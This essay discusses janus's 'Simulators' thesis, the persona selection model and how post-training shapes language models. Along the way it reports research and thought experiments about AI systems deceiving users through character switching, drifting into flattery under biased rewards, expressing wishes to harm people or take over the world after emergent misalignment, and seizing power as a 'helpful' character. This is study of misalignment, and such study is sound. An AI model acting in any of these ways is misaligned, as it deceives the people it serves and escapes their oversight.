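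Language models now play far better chess than those of 2024. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for a model called QUEEN. Seven rounds of training on the results of search raised its rating from 1782, so its strength doesn't show how well a model can play just by predicting human games.

### Asking for a superintelligence

A reader of "Simulators" doubted that a much stronger GPT, told that it was a superintelligent AI, would write as one. Because people wrote its training text, the reader argued, it would write as a human pretending to be one. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability that a text under such a heading is genuine. To raise that to even odds, the prompt would have to contain something that a superintelligence would be a million times more likely to write than a human would. Even the factors of an enormous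 number would not be enough, since a human could have chosen the primes and multiplied them to get the number.

Another reader proposed labelling every training text with its date and number of citations, and prompting the model with the labels of a highly cited paper from 2040. These labels make the model less likely to write fiction, but no training text has that date, so training has never tested the model's guesses about it. Even less extreme prompts are difficult. In the debate over Habryka's review, one participant observed that base models struggle to combine kinds of knowledge seldom found in the same person, as in a scientifically sound rap about giving blood. These are problems with prompting and do not refute the thesis.

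### Imitating novices and students

Models trained on human chess moves can be steered to different strengths. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the parameters of a strong chess network and trained an added component that reads a written prompt. The predicted moves then varied continuously with the rating named in the prompt. This fits the comparison of a predictor to an actress who plays different characters, though UniMaia is not a plain language model.

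Assistants have more trouble. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations in which teachers practised on AI systems playing primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile of knowledge and misconceptions. In 66.9 per cent of the departures from the profile in a subtraction lesson, the AI showed knowledge or used methods that the pupil should not have had. The researchers had selected conversations with at least one departure, so this figure describes the kind of error and not how often errors occur.

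Xu and colleagues then tested five model configurations on the situations in which a simulated pupil had earlier been too competent for its profile. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7 per cent of cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70 to 90 per cent when it also saw the earlier conversation. More capable models generally did better, but a high reasoning setting made GPT-5.5 slightly worse in conversation.

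*Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) compares how well models solve mathematics questions with how well they predict students' wrong answers. The smallest drop in a model's score was from 92.4 per cent on the first task to 66.3 per cent on the second, and the largest was from 74.1 to 40.6 per cent. Some drop is to be expected, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Models can also get the style wrong. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models prompted to think aloud as novices were more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than real learners.

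*StudentSim* (2026) describes a common explanation, the "competence paradox", in which a model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of a weak student. Post-training strengthens these habits and no longer rewards prediction alone, so an assistant's failures are weak evidence against a thesis about predictors. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them would be a fairer test.

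Binz, Akata and colleagues made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured each model's log loss on the participants' responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every pairing. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Over four generations of Qwen models, the base models improved while the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 to 0.16.

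The improvement in base models fits the thesis, since better predictors came closer to human responses, including their mistakes and biases. But the test is easier than a rollout, because the prompt contained the participant's real earlier responses and the model never had to continue from its own. Later training need not make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, and it predicted people better, even on new tasks.

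When Binz and colleagues added details about a person to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, both base models and assistants hardly changed their predictions of that person's responses. This held even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. A base model may therefore predict people well in general but fail to simulate the particular person a prompt describes.

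A model simulating a novice who blunders 70 per cent of the time also has to blunder at that rate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests this by giving models a set of probabilities and asking for samples that match. The error is the share of probability that would have to move for the samples to match. OLMo-2's error was 0.236 before post-training and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.442. The base models in three other families also did better than their instruction-tuned versions, but all of these base models failed when they had to choose among five options.

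## Whether the model has goals of its own, from base models to the assistants of 2026

A model that can play both murderers and saints might also have goals of its own, just as an actress who plays them wants to get paid. The writer Gwern remarked that anyone who uses GPT long enough comes to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected in "Simulators" that if GPT wanted to predict text well, instrumental convergence suggests it would also try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and resist being shut down. Janus had seen no sign of this, and argued that training on prediction gives a model no incentive to do any of it.

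### Why training on prediction does not reward steering

Suppose that at some point in a story the writer continues with a surprise 70 per cent of the time and a cliché 30 per cent of the time. The token after the surprise costs even a good model 2 nats of log loss, while the token after the cliché costs 0.1. If the model gives the surprise a probability of q, its expected loss over the two tokens is

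−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) + (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1).

The bracket is the loss on the second token. It does not contain q, because the writer has already chosen the first token and the model's prediction can't change it. The total loss is therefore lowest at the true value, q = 0.7. If the model instead wrote the first token itself during training and was then scored on the second, the average loss on the second token would be 2q + 0.1(1 − q), and the model could reduce it by writing clichés.

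Some other kinds of training do work like this. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces samples and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, so the first can do better by avoiding difficult subjects. Janus mentions one that drew anime characters and always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it.

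The first qualification to Janus's argument concerns attention, which lets a model's computation at one token use results from earlier tokens. Training improves those earlier results partly to help later predictions, even if the prediction made at the time gets somewhat worse. Training may therefore lead a model reading a detective story to work out who the murderer is long before the text reveals it. This is a kind of looking ahead, but it affects only the model's internal results, not the words of the story.

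A more serious qualification is that incentives do not determine what a model learns. One reader of "Simulators" worried that a model might accept a high loss at first to manipulate people into giving it resources for predicting later text. Janus answered that training does not select for this, but granted that nobody understood models well enough to rule it out. A model that prefers easily predicted text, but has never had a chance to bring it about, can have the same training loss as a model with no such preference. Janus knew of no convincing reason to expect the first kind of model. Janus added that if inner alignment did fail and a model came to care about the consequences of its outputs, it might well care about something other than prediction.

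The training text is also fixed only within a single training run. People publish what models write, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

Once people act on a model's predictions, accuracy may no longer determine what the model should predict. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast of a run on their bank. If it gives a run a 2 per cent chance, they stay calm and the chance is 2 per cent. If it gives 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 per cent. Either forecast would be correct once published. The expected log loss is about 0.098 nats for the first and 0.056 for the second, so a model that chose the forecast with the lower loss would choose the second and make a run almost certain.

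Hubinger and colleagues discuss such self-fulfilling predictions in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Ordinary pre-training (the initial training on prediction) doesn't teach a model to choose the forecast with the lower loss, since its forecasts don't affect the training text, but it doesn't teach the model to choose the harmless one either. A predictor can therefore do damage through such predictions without having goals. Further training on the results of its published forecasts would reward it for making the world more predictable.

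### A model without goals and a character with them

In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described what janus's view implied for safety. A human who had to predict the text of a manuscript at Oxford might call the librarian and ask. GPT would not do this, he wrote, even if it could explain how to make the call, and he did not expect better versions to do it either. He therefore saw little danger in a pure predictor, but did see danger in one that successfully simulated an agent. A future superintelligence trained to simulate Darth Vader would be dangerous because Vader is. A character trained to be helpful might also be dangerous if it decided that seizing power would make it a better helper and then forced its help on everyone.

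Bostrom's argument about convergence then applies to the character instead of the model. A simulated agent that wants something has the usual reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. If a program carries out what the character writes, it matters little in practice that the underlying model is indifferent. Alexander was unsure whether thinking about simulators told us anything about safety that we could not learn by thinking about agents directly. But the simulator view does suggest that a developer might be able to replace a bad character without having to overcome a model that wants to keep it.

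Alexander also held that the model is still a simulator after post-training. If developers punish it for simulating bad characters, it simulates good ones, and eventually it almost always simulates the same one, the Assistant. Whether this is right depends on what reinforcement learning does to a predictor.

### When reinforcement learning leaves a model a predictor

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own text and training rewards it according to the result, so janus's argument about incentives no longer applies. But there is a case in which the trained model can still count as a predictor. Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability of writing a text x, and r(x) the reward for that text. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, so that training maximises

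E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the new model, E is the average over the texts it writes, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over those same texts. The best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows because the quantity being maximised equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), and the last divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same.

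The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model gives the prior probability of each text, and exp(r(x)/β) serves as the evidence, much as a blunder in the earlier chess example was evidence that the player was a novice. On this reading, the trained model's predictions are the base model's predictions conditioned on the text having earned its reward.

β determines how far the predictions move. If one text receives 0.01 more reward than another, the odds between them shift by about 1 per cent at β = 1, but by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.001. When β is this small, a slight bias in the raters can change which reply the model usually gives. Suppose a base model gives a candid reply 99.9 per cent of the time and a flattering one 0.1 per cent of the time, and raters score flattery 0.01 higher. Flattery remains at about 0.1 per cent at β = 1, but rises to about 96 per cent at β = 0.001.

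In the comments on "Simulators", Janus gave two reasons why practice in 2022 departed from this ideal result. OpenAI and Anthropic used very small penalties, or perhaps none. An Anthropic paper used a weight of 0.001, which amounts to updating on the same evidence a thousand times. Developers also stopped training long before it reached the best possible model, so the final model depended on the path training took as well as on the formula.

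Even in the ideal case, the model could have goals in the ordinary sense. A chess model conditioned on White having won will choose White's early moves because they tend to lead to a win. Treating reinforcement learning as conditioning explains where such behaviour comes from, but a conditioned predictor may still act like a player determined to win.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out Anthropic's account of what post-training does. They do not claim that the account is original, and they cite "Simulators" among its sources. They propose that during pre-training a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and acquires a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant. If an example shows the Assistant giving reply y to request x, the hypotheses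 under which it would give that reply become more probable and the others less so. On this account, one should predict a chatbot's behavior mostly by asking what the resulting character would do.

The account allows the Assistant to have skills that no character in the pre-training text had. For example, no such character knew Anthropic's format for operating software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it. The account also doesn't require a single, perfectly consistent Assistant, because the conversation still gives the model evidence about which version is speaking.

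Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour has broad effects. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The same pattern appeared in a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which sometimes answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, such as by giving the number of American states as 38.

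One reader objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly would have seemed to confirm the account too. One author replied that the training code did not look like ordinary carelessness. In each example, the model had only a few lines to fill in, and those lines always contained a security hole. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples added an unrequested command giving every user of a computer full access to a file.

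The repetition matters more than the reader acknowledged. Suppose that one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and that malicious programmers put a security hole in 90 per cent of short tasks, while the rest do so in 10 per cent. If the same person leaves a hole in each of four tasks, the odds that they are malicious are 9⁴/999, or more than six to one. This explains the direction of the effect but not its size, because the retrained models still behaved maliciously only rarely. The reader was also right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than explanations made afterwards.

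A variation on the experiment supports the account better. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. With those prompts, the code showed only that the Assistant did what the user asked.

### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour, and describe a range of views. At one end is the view that the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. The model has no goals of its own, and any goals belong to the character. This view extends janus's view of base models to assistants, although some versions allow small additions such as a filter on sexual content.

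The view at the other end is that the model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. On this view, the model has goals of its own, perhaps quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. If this were true, the assumption of inner alignment in janus's footnote would be false, and knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the system does.

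The router view falls between the two. It holds that a simple mechanism for choosing characters can serve an end that no character has. Suppose that a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character lies. Similarly, a system trained to keep users engaged might keep switching to whichever character they found most engaging.

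Models' behavior outside the chat format gives some evidence against the strongest shoggoth view, in which a hidden agent uses the Assistant as a mask. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as part of a conversation, the model treated the request as a line in a data file and continued the file, as a base model might. If there were a hidden agent, one might expect some sign of its goals when the model wasn't playing the Assistant, though a cautious agent might not show them.

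### The coin-flip test

In another test, Marks and colleagues did find something beyond plain prediction. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. In one version, the task for heads is to work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and the task for tails is to write a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it. The model is therefore writing the user's words, whereas post-training had concentrated on the Assistant's.

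Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers then paired each of five tasks that the model preferred with each of five that it avoided, and assigned heads and tails both ways round, making 50 prompts. They compared only the probabilities of the two results, scaled to sum to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

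The test bears on janus's claim that the outcomes a model predicts may favour a simulated agent's interests, oppose them or do neither. The base model behaves as the claim would suggest, since its predictions for the coin do not depend on what the Assistant would like. The post-trained model's predictions favour the outcome the Assistant prefers, even for an event that the Assistant does not control. If the coin is fair, they are also poor predictions, since the 88-to-1 split, scaled in the same way, has an average loss of about 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

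This shows that a base model can lose a property in post-training. It is not a counterexample to the thesis as janus defined it, because the thesis covers only models that are inner-aligned to prediction and concerns what they *can* simulate.

It is less clear why the predictions lean. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, so that the simulated user shares its tastes. The model may also have learned to expect stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues caution that their observations do little to decide between these views, and conclude only that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor. Repeating the test with a coin that decides a stranger's task instead of the Assistant's would help. If the effect disappeared, shared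 tastes would be a less likely explanation.

Jan Kulveit, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of prediction, commented briefly that the whole account was a year or two behind the best understanding of these systems. He said it did not fit models with character training very well, meaning models whose developers deliberately train a particular personality into the Assistant. He did not explain where the account fails for such models, so his objection is hard to assess. Another reader pointed out that the coin-flip result was new.

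### If reinforcement learning comes to dominate

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a reason to think that janus's thesis will matter less for future systems, even if it is true of predictors. He argues that an AI that does impressive things must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. It can imitate people who already know them, as language models mostly do, or search for actions that bring about a desired result. Systems that search are ruthless by default, because they use any means that raises their score. If the aim is for people to be happy, for example, forcibly drugging them might count as success.

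Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could develop whole new sciences, as humanity did after the Stone Age. He thinks today's models could not. To do so, later models would have to keep updating their parameters with their own discoveries, and would need some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. He argues that errors would pile up unless the models tested their ideas by results. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would shrink towards nothing, and the human-like characters learned from it would disappear too.

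A reader suggested interrupting this process with regular character training. Byrnes replied that such training relies on patterns in human writing. After a statement that the Assistant will be honest, a model predicts honest replies because they usually follow such statements in human text. If everyone on the internet who promised to be honest had gone on to lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. He argued that the further a model moves from human text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work.

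This argument concerns possible future systems. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that current models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers used half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information the model takes in. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, although this kind of training does little to keep it readable.

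A small change can still have large effects. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will almost never solve it, but if reinforcement learning raises that to 95 per cent, the model will solve it about 36 per cent of the time. Training has only made the right steps more likely, since the model could already take each of them.

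One reader argued that a model's goals might take very little information to specify, far less than the facts it knows, yet matter much more for safety. Byrnes largely agreed, but did not think goals must therefore come from reinforcement learning. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once a program can carry out such plans, a pattern learned from human text becomes goal-directed behaviour.

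*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* takes a more doubtful view of today's systems. It argues that reasoning models outperform larger models such as GPT-4.5 because they do more than simulate a character. Claude still has a recognisable personality after being trained to reason, but the essay argues that a heavily trained Claude probably would not resemble a person with the same quirks who learned the way humans do.

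Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. Programs such as AlphaZero have, after all, become superhuman at chess and Go without imitating human games. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find that the persona account became a worse guide to how assistants behaved. In the discussion that followed, one of them and a reader suggested that reinforcement learning might also keep reshaping the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the original text, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper.
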